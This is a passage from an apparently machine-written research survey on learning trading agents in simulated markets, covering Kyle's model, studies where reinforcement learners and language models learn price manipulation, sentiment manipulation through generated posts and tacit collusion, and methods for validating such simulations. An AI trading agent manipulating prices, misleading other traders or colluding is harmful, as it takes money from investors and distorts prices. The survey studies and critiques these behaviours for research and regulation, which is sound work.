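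Friedrich and Teichmann then charged the informed trader a fee for each share. With a fee of 1 and an average value of 0.5, the trader should not trade when the share is worth between −0.5 and 1.5 (values can be negative in this model). The network did not trade when the value was between −0.54 and 1.44. But fees of 0.5 or less had no visible effect, although in theory they should also create a smaller range without trading.

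### When rivals know the same thing

Now suppose that N traders know v. Each allows for the others' orders as well as its own, so its best choice becomes β = 1/((N + 1)λ). The market maker still breaks even, which gives

total profit = σvσu · √N/(N + 1).

With σv and σu both equal to 1, the results are:

| Informed traders | Order of each, per unit of v − p₀ | How far the price moves from p₀ to v | Total profit | Profit of each |
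|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 91% | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Adding a single rival hardly reduces total profit, but the first trader loses more than half of what it earned alone. When either trader buys more, it also raises the price the other pays, which it has no reason to take into account. The two therefore order 1.41 in total, compared with 1 for a single trader.

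Competition matters even more when there are many rounds of trading. A lone informed trader can then spread out its orders and hide them among those of the noise traders, which Vives calls camouflage in *Information and Learning in Markets* (2009). In 1992, Holden and Subrahmanyam added rivals with the same information to Kyle's model. According to *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011), each one then tries to trade before the others, and the price reveals their information almost immediately. So a trader loses its monopoly of information once even one other trader learns the same thing. In a market of learning traders, this can happen without any leak, because the others may learn to infer the information from the price, as in Chan and colleagues' market.

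Traders compete less fiercely when their information differs. Suppose each of ten traders sees v plus an independent error with the same variance as v. Solving the model in the same way gives a total profit of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for ten traders who know v exactly. Each trader is less sure of the value and orders less, so the price moves only 77% of the way to v instead of 91%. Foster and Viswanathan studied traders with this kind of partial information in 1996. *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders* (2026) proves that their model has an equilibrium for any number of trading rounds if the traders' information is equally good but not identical.

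### A trader that learns to move the price

A trader with no private information can still profit if other traders react to price movements it causes. Regulators call this market manipulation, and many countries ban it. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) tested whether a program would manipulate the market without being told to.

The program traded in a double auction with 900 other traders, whose orders depended partly on the share's fundamental value, partly on recent price trends and partly on chance. A genetic algorithm searched for the most profitable sequence of 800 decisions, each to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. In the best sequence found after 15 million simulated runs, the program bought heavily at the start. The other traders' trend-following then pushed the price higher, and the program sold at a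 profit.

Mizuta also ran the search on fixed prices taken from the same market without the program. The best sequence then consisted mostly of share purchases, because the shares were trading below their fundamental value, and it involved no manipulation.

The comparison is good evidence that the manipulation came from price impact rather than the search method. But this market was unusually easy to manipulate. The maximum weight a trader could put on past trends was 100 times the maximum for fundamental value, and the program could hold any number of shares. The other traders' random numbers were also the same in every run, so the search could fit each decision to reactions that no real trader could foresee. Mizuta ran the whole search only once. One success is enough to show that such learning is possible, as Mizuta argues, but it doesn't show how often it would happen.

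### Removing the price impact

Mizuta's comparison suggests a general test for market power. A researcher runs the market with and without the trader, using the same random numbers, then calculates what the trader would have earned if it had placed its original orders at the prices from the run without it. The trader's actual profit minus this amount is the value of its influence on the price.

Suppose that a stock's price would stay at 100 without a manipulator. The manipulator buys 100 shares at an average of 102, trend-followers push the price up, and it sells at an average of 107, for a profit of 500. The same orders would have earned nothing at a constant price of 100, so the whole profit came from its influence on the price. Kyle's informed trader, in contrast, earns less because of its influence. In the example, it earns 5,000 on its 1,000 shares, but it would have earned 10,000 if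 it could have bought them all at 100.

A rerun with the same orders therefore detects manipulation but not the advantage of holding back. The researcher can find that advantage by replacing the trader with one that has the same information but treats the price as fixed. In Kyle's market, the replacement would earn nothing.

Changing the market's depth is another way to test whether a trader allows for its own influence on the price, because a trader that does should place larger orders when they move the price less. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran this test on language-model traders in a version of Kyle's market. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B did not adjust its orders to the depth. It traded far too much in a thin market, but the same behaviour looked like restraint in a deep one, so testing at only one depth could have made it seem strategic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did adjust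 its orders, and stayed close to the theoretical prediction for competing traders in both markets.

Retraining the trader on prices it cannot move, as Mizuta did, shows whether it learned its strategy because of its price impact. The rerun shows how much the trader earned from that impact. The two tests can give different results because a trader could learn to manipulate prices in one market and then fail to profit from it in another.

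Chance also complicates reruns with language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. Tran and Yu compared identical copies of a market with the same random seeds. The models made the same decision in 94 to 98% of cases when the researchers ran them on their own system, but in only 23 to 45% when they used OpenAI's service. A researcher would therefore need many reruns, including some with nothing changed, to measure how much profits vary by chance. Ren and colleagues report that studies of language-model traders almost never measure the price impact of the traders' orders, so most of these studies provide no evidence about market power.

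### Starting and ending with no shares

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) designed a market where a trader can profit only by influencing the price. The trader starts with no shares and must end with none after 21 trades. If its orders did not affect the price, the price would move at random and no strategy would make a profit on average.

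Profit is possible because large orders in this market move the price less per share than small ones. Suppose an order for one share moves the price by 1, an order for four shares moves it by only 2, and the trader trades at the midpoint between the prices before and after each order. Starting at a price of 100, the trader buys four shares one at a time for a total of 408, which raises the price to 104. It then sells all four at once. The price falls only to 102, so the trader receives 4 × 103 = 412, a profit of 4. If impact were proportional to order size, the sale would bring the price back to 100, and the trader would receive 408 and gain nothing.

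This opportunity may not exist in real markets. The square-root law describes the effect of a whole large order, which investors usually split into many small trades. If a model applies such a law to each small trade separately, a trader can push up the price cheaply. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a rule under which the effect grows even more slowly with order size, so that an order ten times as large has a lasting effect on the price that is only about 26% greater.

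They trained a reinforcement learner with DDPG, the method that Gufler and colleagues used, on 500 practice runs and tested it on another 1,000. It made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower levels of volatility. The best strategy they found with full knowledge of the market earned about five times as much on average. A conventional program that first estimated price impact from 500 simulated orders lost money at every level of volatility. When it used 5,000 orders instead, it did better than the learner at the lowest level.

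At the highest level of volatility, no method made a statistically significant profit, even with full knowledge of how prices reacted. The researchers based this level on the price movements of Microsoft shares. The other two levels were less than a fifth as high, so the learner succeeded only in markets much calmer than the one the researchers considered realistic.

The design of the reward also makes it unclear how much the learner discovered. The published formula counts the price times the quantity of a purchase as a gain, although a purchase costs money. The learner bought in the first 20 trades and sold everything in the last one. When the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first and bought back at the end, and they attribute the direction to the form of the reward. Both patterns are profitable in this market, and the rule against holding shares at the end forces the final trade.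 The learner may therefore have found a profitable pattern without learning that it could profit by moving the price.

### One large trader among 20,000

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one large trader in a market with 20,000 small ones, most of whom tend to buy after the price has risen. An evolutionary search chose the 530 weights of the large trader's neural network. The network learned to buy shares, push up the price and then sell, and it repeated this cycle about nine times in 2,000 trading days. Its average return was 37.7%, and it made a profit in all 20 test runs. Traders with simple fixed rules, such as following the trend or buying after falls, made small losses.

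When the researchers simplified the market to a few equations and removed the small traders, the price cycles continued at almost the same size. In these equations a formula fills the large trader's orders, so nobody has to take the other side and lose money. Some of the large trader's profit in the full simulation may therefore come from the price rule rather than from exploiting the small traders' tendency to follow the crowd. The price rule also caused the swings between 92 and 112 in the earlier example with five traders.

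The simplified equations also produced the cycles only when impact grew with the square root of order size. The cycles disappeared when impact was proportional to order size. The paper is inconsistent about how proportional impact would affect a market made up only of small traders. The abstract describes that market as always stable, but the main text describes it as unstable when herding is moderately strong. It is therefore safest to read the title as a claim about one set of equations.

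### Influencing what others believe

A trader can also try to influence other traders directly. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a reinforcement learner control over its orders and the tone of social media posts that a language model wrote for it. A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their tone. Both traded in a simulated exchange that replayed historical orders for eight stocks and an index fund.

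The learner's average profit was $803 with the posts and $533 without them, an increase of about 50%. Byrd concludes that it learned to manipulate the other trader, but the results only weakly support this. The other trader's average loss grew only from $17.30 to $19.75, so almost none of the extra $270 came directly from the trader the posts were supposed to mislead. The learner could have profited from the replayed orders after the other trader moved the price, but Byrd does not trace where the money came from.

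The increase could also be due to chance. Profits typically varied by well over $1,000 from one trial to the next, and each experiment had only 20 trials per security. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the increase would be almost $200. Both experiments used the same days, so comparing them day by day might give a more precise estimate.

Traders can also influence beliefs through the price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models markets in contracts on future events, where traders shift their beliefs part of the way towards the current price. Suppose an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 60. A trader who believed 50 and moves a fifth of the way now believes 52, so they will help bring the price back down. If all traders moved the whole way, they would believe 60 and the price would stay there. In the model, markets are harder to manipulate when there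 are more traders, when traders agree more to begin with, and when traders learn less from the price.

Learning from prices therefore weakens a monopoly of information, because other traders can catch up with the informed one, but it also makes it easier to gain market power by misleading them.

In *Binary Option Market Manipulation by Influencing Belief Dynamics* (2025), a trader with much more purchasing power than the others swings the price, and the weaker traders' beliefs follow the price. The model calculates how such a trader could move the price while causing as little surprise as possible. In theory, a regulator who watched only prices could miss this manipulation.

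### Do limits help?

In the market of 20,000, the large trader earned an average return of 36.7% with a 10% limit on daily price movements, almost as much as the 37.6% it earned without one. The cycles lasted for months, so the trader had little need for large daily movements.

Limits on a trader's size work better, but only if they are strict. Zhou and colleagues trained the large trader with starting capital ranging from 1% to 10% of the value of the tradable shares, and its best strategy made a profit each time.

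| Starting capital, as a share of tradable value | Best return | Profit, as a share of tradable value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 128% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 222% | 11.1% |
| 2% | 312% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 168% | 1.7% |

Cutting the trader's capital from 10% to 5% hardly reduced its profit in money. Kyle's model suggests why a moderate limit has little effect. If λ stays the same, an informed trader that can buy only half of its ideal order still earns three quarters of the profit, because it pays less for each share. The limit would have to be about 29% of the ideal order to halve the profit.

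A limit on holdings also doesn't restrict posts, or orders that a trader cancels before anyone can accept them. Byrd's learner could never hold more than 1,000 shares, with or without the posts. In earlier work, Byrd found that a reinforcement learner can learn to spoof, which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel.

Mizuta suggests requiring developers to prevent their programs from manipulating markets, and Tsaknaki and colleagues recommend building such constraints into the training. Training on fixed prices would remove the incentive to manipulate, but the trader would also not learn to limit its orders. A modeller could instead reward the trader with the smaller of its actual profit and the profit the same orders would have earned if they had not moved the price. The manipulator in the earlier example would receive nothing instead of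 500. Kyle's informed trader would still receive its actual profit of 5,000, and would still have a reason to limit its orders. This method requires a simulator that can rerun the market without the trader, so a firm could use it in training but not in live trading.

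## Can learning traders collude without agreeing to?

Two traders that know what a share is worth can both earn more if each buys less than it would when competing. Suppose again that the share is worth 110, its average value is 100, and each share ordered raises the price by 0.005.

| | First trader's order | Second trader's order | Price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
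| Both compete | 667 | 667 | 106.67 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 500 | 500 | 105 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| The first trader cheats | 750 | 500 | 106.25 | 2,813 | 1,875 |

Cheating earns the first trader an extra 313 once. If the other trader responds by competing, each of them earns 278 less per period than in the cartel. A trader that values next period's profit at 95% of today's would lose about 515 over two periods of competition, so the threat of competition is enough to deter it from cheating. Economists call this tacit collusion. It requires no agreement, but each trader must be able to tell when the other has cheated.

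*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) traces the concern that learning programs might collude to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues. In that study, programs that set the prices of competing products learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish rivals that undercut them. Collusion is harder in a share market, where traders don't see each other's orders and random trading disturbs the price. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether learning programs can collude there too.

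### Learning from a table of values

Their traders use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in (a state) and a column for each order it can place. Each entry Q(s, x) estimates the total profit, now and later, from placing order x in state s. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′)].

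Here π is the profit just made, s′ is the state that follows, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest entry in that state's row. The discount factor ρ sets the weight given to future profits, and the forgetting rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old.

Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and the entry is 1,000. The order earns 60 and leads to a state whose best entry is 1,020. The new evidence is 60 + 0.95 × 1,020 = 1,029, so the entry rises to 1,000.29.

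The program usually places the order with the highest entry, but sometimes it explores by picking an order at random. Dou and colleagues start with exploration only and let the probability of exploring shrink towards zero. In their main setting, this probability takes about 14 million periods to halve.

### A market with two informed traders

The market extends Kyle's model. A new asset trades in each period. Two Q-learners know its value v, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1, and they trade alongside three other participants.

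- Noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of σu, which is 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 100 in the high-noise setting.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about v. They buy when the price is below the average value and sell when it is above, trading ξ shares for each 1 of difference. In the main setting, ξ is 500.
- A market maker sets the price to keep both its own holdings and its pricing errors small. It learns how to do this by fitting straight lines to the last 10,000 periods.

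Dou and colleagues compare the learners with two benchmarks. If I informed traders compete, each one orders

(v − v̄)/((I + 1)λ),

where v̄ is the average value and λ the price impact of one share. In a cartel that maximises joint profit, each orders

(v − v̄)/(2Iλ).

For two traders and the same λ, the cartel's orders are a quarter smaller, as in the example with 667 and 500 shares. The researchers then measure how far the learners' profit has moved from the competitive level towards the cartel's:

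Δ = (learners' profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit).

A Δ of 0 means competition and a Δ of 1 means a perfect cartel.

Each learner sees the last price, the last value and the current value. The program rounds prices to 31 levels and each of the two values to 10 levels, which makes 3,100 states. With 15 possible orders, each table has 46,500 entries. The researchers ran 1,000 independent sessions for every setting.

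### Low noise: a threat that works through the price

With little noise, the learners reached an average Δ of about 0.75 and earned about 10% more than competing traders would. They did this with a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter described in 1984. Each trader places small orders while the price stays moderate and switches to large ones once it moves too far.

The last price can reveal a cheater only if noise is low. Because the information-insensitive investors trade 500 shares for each 1 that the price moves, λ is about 0.002. If v is 1 above its average and one trader switches from the cartel's order to the competitive one, the price rises by about 0.08. Noise typically moves the price by 0.0002 in the low-noise setting, so the rise is obvious, but by 0.2 in the high-noise setting, which hides it.

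Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain this kind of collusion only if noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors. When there are few, the market maker infers the asset's value from the orders, as in Kyle's model, so informed traders must keep their orders small to hide what they know. The price then consists largely of noise, whatever σu is, and traders can learn too little from it about each other's orders to sustain collusion.

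The programs arrive at the strategy without any reasoning about each other.

1. While exploration dominates, each learner faces a rival that orders at random. Large orders do best against such a rival, so both tables favour large orders in every state.
2. As exploration fades, both learners place large orders and the price moves a long way. These orders earn less than they did against a random rival, so the entries for states that follow a large price move fall.
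3. After a moderate price move, a large order leads to one of those poor states, so its entry falls too. The entries for small orders hardly change, because the learners rarely use them. Once small orders have the highest entries, both learners switch to them. Prices then stay moderate, and the small orders keep earning well.

The tables still favour large orders after a large price move, and this works as the punishment.

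To check for punishment, the researchers forced one trained learner to place a larger order for a single period. It earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both placed large orders and earned less than usual. They then returned to small orders. A burst of noise orders had the same effect if it was at least 2.5% of a learner's average order. The program rounds the price to 31 levels, so it is unsurprising that the learners did not respond to a burst of 0.25%.

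The most convincing test hid the last price from the learners. They could no longer detect cheating, and Δ fell to zero. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.95 increased collusion, as expected if the prospect of losing later profits deters cheating.

Dou and colleagues also show that the learners' responses closely match the theory of price triggers. This match is weaker evidence, because they chose the theoretical model's punishment length, punishment probability and price threshold to fit the learners' behaviour.

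### High noise: large orders lost to bad luck

The learners also earned more than competing traders when noise was high, but they did not punish each other. When one placed a larger order, its rival did not respond, and the first trader went back to its usual order in the next period. Changing ρ made almost no difference.

The researchers attribute these profits to a bias in learning. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 9. If a lucky streak raises the table's entry for the large order to 13, the learner keeps placing large orders and the entry falls back to 10. If an unlucky streak lowers the entry to 7, the learner switches to the small order and rarely tries the large one again, so the entry stays too low. Large orders are more prone to this error because noise changes the profit on every share. The learners therefore discard large orders too readily, which happens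 to benefit them both.

A high forgetting rate makes this worse because each entry depends on fewer trades. In the high-noise setting, when v is 1 above its average, noise typically changes the profit on a competitive order by about 33. With α = 0.01, this leaves a typical error of about 2.4 in the table. That is not much smaller than the true difference in profit, since the cartel's order earns only about 3.5 less than the competitive one against a competing rival. With α = 0.001, the error shrinks to about 0.7, and the learners' Δ falls to about 0.2.

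Other researchers had found similar effects in product markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), Hansen and colleagues (2022) showed that too little exploration can produce outcomes that look like collusion. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made with other choices. A trader that knew its price impact could calculate those profits for all 15 orders after every trade, so it could correct its entry for a large order without trying that order again. Dou and colleagues reply that such methods assume detailed knowledge of the market, and that a wrong model would mislead the trader.

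At intermediate noise levels, with σu from about 3 to 20, neither mechanism works well and Δ is lower. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the outcome as collusive at low and high noise "but not in the middle".

### What the profits amount to

When λ is the same, a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors, so a Δ of 0.75 is a gain of about 9%. In the main setting, the formulas give each trader about 49 per period under competition and 55 in a cartel. The learners earned about 54. They did slightly better than the learners of Gufler and colleagues, who fell short of their benchmark when they learned together.

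The choice of possible orders also makes a high Δ easy to reach. All 15 lie between slightly less than the cartel's order and slightly more than the competitive one, so two traders that picked among them at random would have a Δ of about 0.68. This doesn't undermine the low-noise result, since the learners did compete when they could not see the last price. But with high noise and α = 0.01, Δ was about 0.7, roughly what traders would achieve without learning anything. Higher forgetting rates raised Δ to between 0.8 and 0.9, so the bias against large orders is probably real, but most of the profit could come from the narrow range of orders.

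More traders should make collusion harder. With low noise, Δ fell as the number of learners rose from four to nine. With high noise, the March 2025 version of the paper reports that Δ rose, which contradicts the paper's theorem. The July version reports that both kinds of collusion weaken as the number of traders grows.

Who loses depends on the amount of noise. With low noise, the information-insensitive investors lost about 108 per period, all of it to the two learners. With high noise, they lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. There are so many information-insensitive investors that λ hardly depends on the learners, so the noise traders' loss of λσu², or 20 with high noise, is about the same whether the learners collude or compete. The extra profit from collusion therefore comes from the information-insensitive investors at both noise levels, although Dou and colleagues conclude that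 collusion through biased learning also takes money from noise traders.

Smaller informed orders also make the price less accurate. At a Δ of 0.75, orders are halfway between the two benchmarks and move the price 58% of the way to the true value, compared with 67% under competition and 50% in a cartel. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders. This ratio would be about 23% lower for these learners than under competition.

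They also report that collusion reduces liquidity, which they measure by how little of an extra noise order ends up with the market maker. By this measure, when noise is low, a competitive market is about twice as liquid as one with a cartel. In the main setting, however, the market maker takes on less than a millionth of a share for each extra share ordered, whether the informed traders compete or collude. The information-insensitive investors absorb the rest. Price impact, a more common measure of liquidity, stays at about 0.002. The loss of liquidity therefore has almost no practical effect in this version of the market.

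### Slow learning, identical traders and other algorithms

The researchers ran each session until neither learner's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row, which took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second during American trading hours, that would be between 3.4 and 8,500 years. Profits may settle long before strategies do, so these figures could overstate how long the learners need, but real markets would change many times before the strategies settled.

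Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that they deliberately chose the simplest algorithm. With 400 processor cores, all the sessions of one experiment finished within six hours, so a firm could train its program offline. But the price-trigger strategy developed between two programs that learned together, and two firms that trained their programs separately might end up with triggers that don't match.

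The traders in the main experiments also used the same algorithm with the same settings. The researchers argue that real trading firms often build on similar models. They also tested learners with different forgetting rates. When noise was low, both traders had a Δ between about 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination of rates. The table shows one trader's Δ when noise was high.

| | Other trader's α is 0.1 | Other trader's α is 0.001 |
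|---|---|---|
| Trader's own α is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Trader's own α is 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A trader earns more with the more accurate algorithm, whatever the other trader uses, but both earn less when both use it than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Joshi and colleagues found for technical trading. Competing firms would probably improve their algorithms until most of the extra profit was gone.

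Dou and colleagues reply that an upgrade would provoke the rival to upgrade too. When they let the learners choose their own α as well as their orders, both could settle on high values, so restraint can extend to the choice of algorithm. In real trading, however, engineers who want to beat a rival choose the settings, and they can test a better algorithm before using it.

Two later papers study traders that each have a large order to complete and use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) attributes the extra profits to the traders' memory, which agrees with the finding that Q-learners compete when they cannot see the last price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) looks for collusion in the traders' behaviour as well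 as in their profits.

Language models may behave differently from Q-learners. *Ex Machina* compares the two in another setting, where investors decide when to withdraw money from a fund. The Q-learners coordinated but withdrew too early. The language models came closer to the theoretical prediction, though differences in their beliefs made coordination harder.

### Market makers that keep their quotes high

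In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo studied market makers that use Q-learning and compete to offer clients the best price. The clients may know more about the asset than the market makers do. In theory, competition should push quotes down to the level at which market makers just cover their expected losses to informed clients, but the learners' quotes stayed above this level.

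Dou and colleagues point out that these market makers are stateless, meaning that they choose quotes without any information about past prices. They can't punish a rival for undercutting them because they can't detect it. The high quotes must therefore come from the way the programs learn, as with the informed traders in the high-noise setting.

The traders in the two experiments harm investors in different ways. Market makers that keep their quotes high make everyone who trades with them pay more, including people with no information. Informed traders that limit their trading leave the price further from the asset's value, and they profit from those who trade at that price.

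### Planning a bubble together

The Q-learners in the first paper profit by trading less. Goldstein calls them "reactive" because they only update their tables after each outcome. In a second paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji added a planning component that anticipates how today's trades will change later conditions. These learners profit by trading more and moving the price away from value.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes the new market, which contains several informed traders, trend-followers, and arbitrageurs who trade against mispricing but have limited means. When trend-following was strong, the planning learners began to buy together after good news. This pushed the price above the asset's value and drew in the trend-followers. The learners then sold together, and the price fell back. They can also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and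 then buying back.

This kind of coordination faces two difficulties that simple restraint does not.

Suppose two traders have pushed a share worth 100 up to 120 and plan to sell tomorrow. Whoever sells today gets close to 120, while the other has to sell at a lower price. Each therefore wants to sell early, and if both expect this, neither has much reason to build the bubble. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because the traders no longer want to follow it once the price has risen.

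Punishment is also weak. A trader can punish a cheater by refusing to take part in the next bubble, but the cheater loses little if no large bubble was likely to form anyway.

According to the paper, the learners overcame both problems without communicating, by using "compounded price-trigger rules", which make later cooperation depend on a series of past prices instead of just one. The result goes further than Mizuta's, in which a single program learned to manipulate trend-followers and had no partner that might sell first. Both results depend on having trend-followers to exploit, and the paper claims its own only for markets where trend-following is strong.

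### Does it deserve the name collusion?

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), the columnist Aaron Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and related words in the first paper. He objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the paper's abstract rules out any "agreement, communication, or intent".

Ordinary usage supports Brown, and competition law also generally requires an agreement. But economists have used "collusion" more broadly for decades. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents a theory in which firms keep prices high only because each fears the others' response.

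Dou and colleagues define collusion by what traders do. The traders must earn more than they would by competing, and each must be able to gain in the short run, at the others' expense, by deviating. Both mechanisms meet this definition. The researchers concede that the learning bias "may not count as collusion" in the sense used by Calvano and colleagues, who look for punishment, but argue that it raises profits and harms prices in much the same way. Goldstein likewise told Fortune (2025) that under both mechanisms the programs stop trading aggressively and benefit in the long run.

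The definition is too broad, because it also covers traders that earn more by mistake. Two traders that always chose at random among the 15 orders would meet it, although neither would be responding to the other. A stricter test is whether a trader could earn more by permanently changing its strategy while the other trader kept its own. In the low-noise market, the researchers found that small changes did not raise a trader's profit, because the other trader punishes large orders. In the high-noise market, a trader could earn more by learning more accurately and placing larger orders. "Collusion" therefore fits only the first case, and the second is better described as supra-competitive profit from a shared error.

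More accurate learning would remove the profits that come from bias, and traders have a reason to adopt it. But it would not necessarily end collusion through price triggers, which grew stronger when the learners had a longer record of prices and orders.

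## How far do the results carry over to real markets?

Dou and colleagues' programs collude when noise is low and many investors ignore news. Programs on a real exchange might do the same, but only if the exchange resembles the simulation closely enough. Researchers mainly check the resemblance by comparing simulated prices with the stylised facts, estimating the model's settings from data, running the same market with people, or using the model to predict the effect of a new rule.

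### Why matching the stylised facts proves little

A program without any traders can match most of the facts. Suppose it draws each day's return from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 3% on turbulent ones, and one day in ten is turbulent. The kurtosis of these returns is

3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 3⁴)/(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3²)² ≈ 8.3,

compared with 3 for a bell curve, so the tails are fat. If turbulent days come in runs, volatility clusters. The direction of each move is still random, so returns are unpredictable. Any model that switches between calm and turbulence in this way will fit, whatever causes the switching.

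*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several very different models that reproduce such facts. They include the Santa Fe market, Lux and Marchesi's model, and a 2002 model by Giulia Iori that relies on traders influencing one another and on trading costs. In a 2012 model by Reiner Franke and Frank Westerhoff, a strategy attracts traders when it is popular or has earned more, and the gap between price and value also matters. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, because discouraging imitation helps only if imitation is the cause.

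Reproducing what prices did on particular days is harder. Cao and colleagues compared four simulators with the real prices of 50 Chinese shares over 117 trading days in 2025. The correlation between simulated and real returns was 0.26 for their own design, 0.25 and 0.20 for two designs in which a language model makes every trader's decisions, and −0.09 for traders with fixed rules. A correlation of 0.26 means the simulated returns account for about 7% of the variation in the real ones. The language models probably did better than the fixed rules because they could interpret the news. Simulated traders could react to news in roughly the right direction and still interact with each other unrealistically.

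### Estimating the settings

Instead of choosing a model's settings by hand, a researcher can estimate them from real prices. A common method takes a few statistics, such as the kurtosis and the persistence of volatility, and searches for the settings θ that minimise

J(θ) = Σ wₖ · (simulated statisticₖ(θ) − real statisticₖ)²,

where wₖ is larger for statistics that the data measure more precisely. Franke and Westerhoff used estimation to hold a contest between models.

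A model can fit market data well even if its settings are wrong. Suppose volatility depends only on the proportion of trend-followers multiplied by how strongly each one reacts. A market where 20% of traders follow trends with a strength of 3 then has the same volatility as one where 60% do so with a strength of 1, since both products are 0.6. But a rule that limited the strength to 1 would cut the product to 0.2 in the first market and change nothing in the second. A longer record of volatility would not show which of the two matches the real market, but records of individual traders' orders might.

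### Comparing programs with people

In a laboratory market, people trade under the same rules as the programs, so any difference in the outcome comes from the traders. Saxena and colleagues show why such comparisons need more than one measure. They took the theoretical bubble in which every forecast comes true and set its size so that average overpricing was 253%, close to the 240% of the human groups. But the price in this bubble is exactly 60 in most of the 50 periods, so the range covered by the middle half of prices is zero, compared with 214 for people and 279 for the language model Qwen3-14B. Since a researcher can always tune a model to match one number, a better test is how well it matches the other measures.

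The human results are uncertain too. Five of the six groups formed bubbles, which is consistent with a true rate from about 36% to almost 100%. Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in 40% of its runs, so it may not differ from people on this measure. Six people who forecast a price for 50 periods may also behave differently from professionals who trade for years with large sums at stake.

### Predicting the effect of a rule change

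When an exchange changes a rule, a researcher can fit a model to earlier data, predict the effect and compare the prediction with what happens. Suppose an exchange allows smaller price steps for half of its shares. The gap between the best bid and the best offer falls from 10 cents to 7 for those shares and from 10 to 9 for the rest. The gap would probably have shrunk by 1 cent without the change, as it did for the other shares, so the model should have predicted an effect of 2 cents rather than 3.

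Real traders adapt to a new rule, so a model whose traders keep their old strategies may predict badly even if it fitted the old data perfectly. This is one of the best reasons to use learning traders. In Zhou, Chen and Wei's market of 20,000 traders, a 10% limit on daily price movements hardly reduced the manipulator's return. If their explanation is right, months-long price cycles should continue on a real exchange that introduces such a limit, a prediction that others could test.

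### Settings, random numbers and the order of play

A result can also come from an incidental choice in the program, as when a price rule alone made the price swing between 92 and 112. Researchers use sensitivity runs, in which they change the settings, to find out which ones matter. In the doctoral thesis *Developing computerised agent-based models of the stock market*, Seedat (2019) applied two methods to the Santa Fe market. One averages the results of many runs with different settings, so that chance differences cancel out. The other uses a regression to estimate how the settings affect the outcome. Seedat concluded that the Santa Fe model is reasonable.

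The thesis used 172,800 simulations in total. Even this many would cover a large model only sparsely. Ten settings with three possible values each make 59,049 combinations, which leaves about three runs for each. A linear regression needs fewer runs, but it could miss a sudden change, such as the one at the critical proportion of trend-followers in Lux and Marchesi's model.

Three runs of a simulated market can be badly misleading. Saxena and colleagues' market of six different language models formed a bubble in 26 of 50 runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events. A researcher who ran it only three times would have about a one in four chance of getting the same outcome every time, and might conclude that the market always or never forms bubbles. Even with 50 runs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Reliably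 detecting a change that lowered the bubble rate from 52% to 40% would take about 270 runs with the change and 270 without it.

Saxena and colleagues ran five of their bubble-free models only six times each. Six runs without a bubble are consistent with a true bubble rate as high as 39%. This uncertainty matters less for Gemini-3-Flash, which always forecast exactly 60, than for GPT-4o Mini, whose prices varied. The results held when the researchers changed how random the models' replies were and how many of its own past replies each model could see. A second definition of a bubble also gave nearly the same classification, with an agreement score of at least 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

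The order in which traders act can make one of them richer than the others even if it is no more skilled. Suppose that five traders are equally good, but the program always lets the same one go first, which saves it 0.1% a day. After 250 days it will be about 28% richer than it would otherwise have been, and it will look like the best trader. The researcher can check whether the order caused the lead by letting a different trader go first and seeing whether the lead passes to it.

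### Removing one component at a time

To find out what causes a result, researchers remove or change one part of the model and keep the rest the same. Ehrentreich tested the Santa Fe market this way by correcting its mutation step. Another such test was switching off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, which stopped its bubbles.

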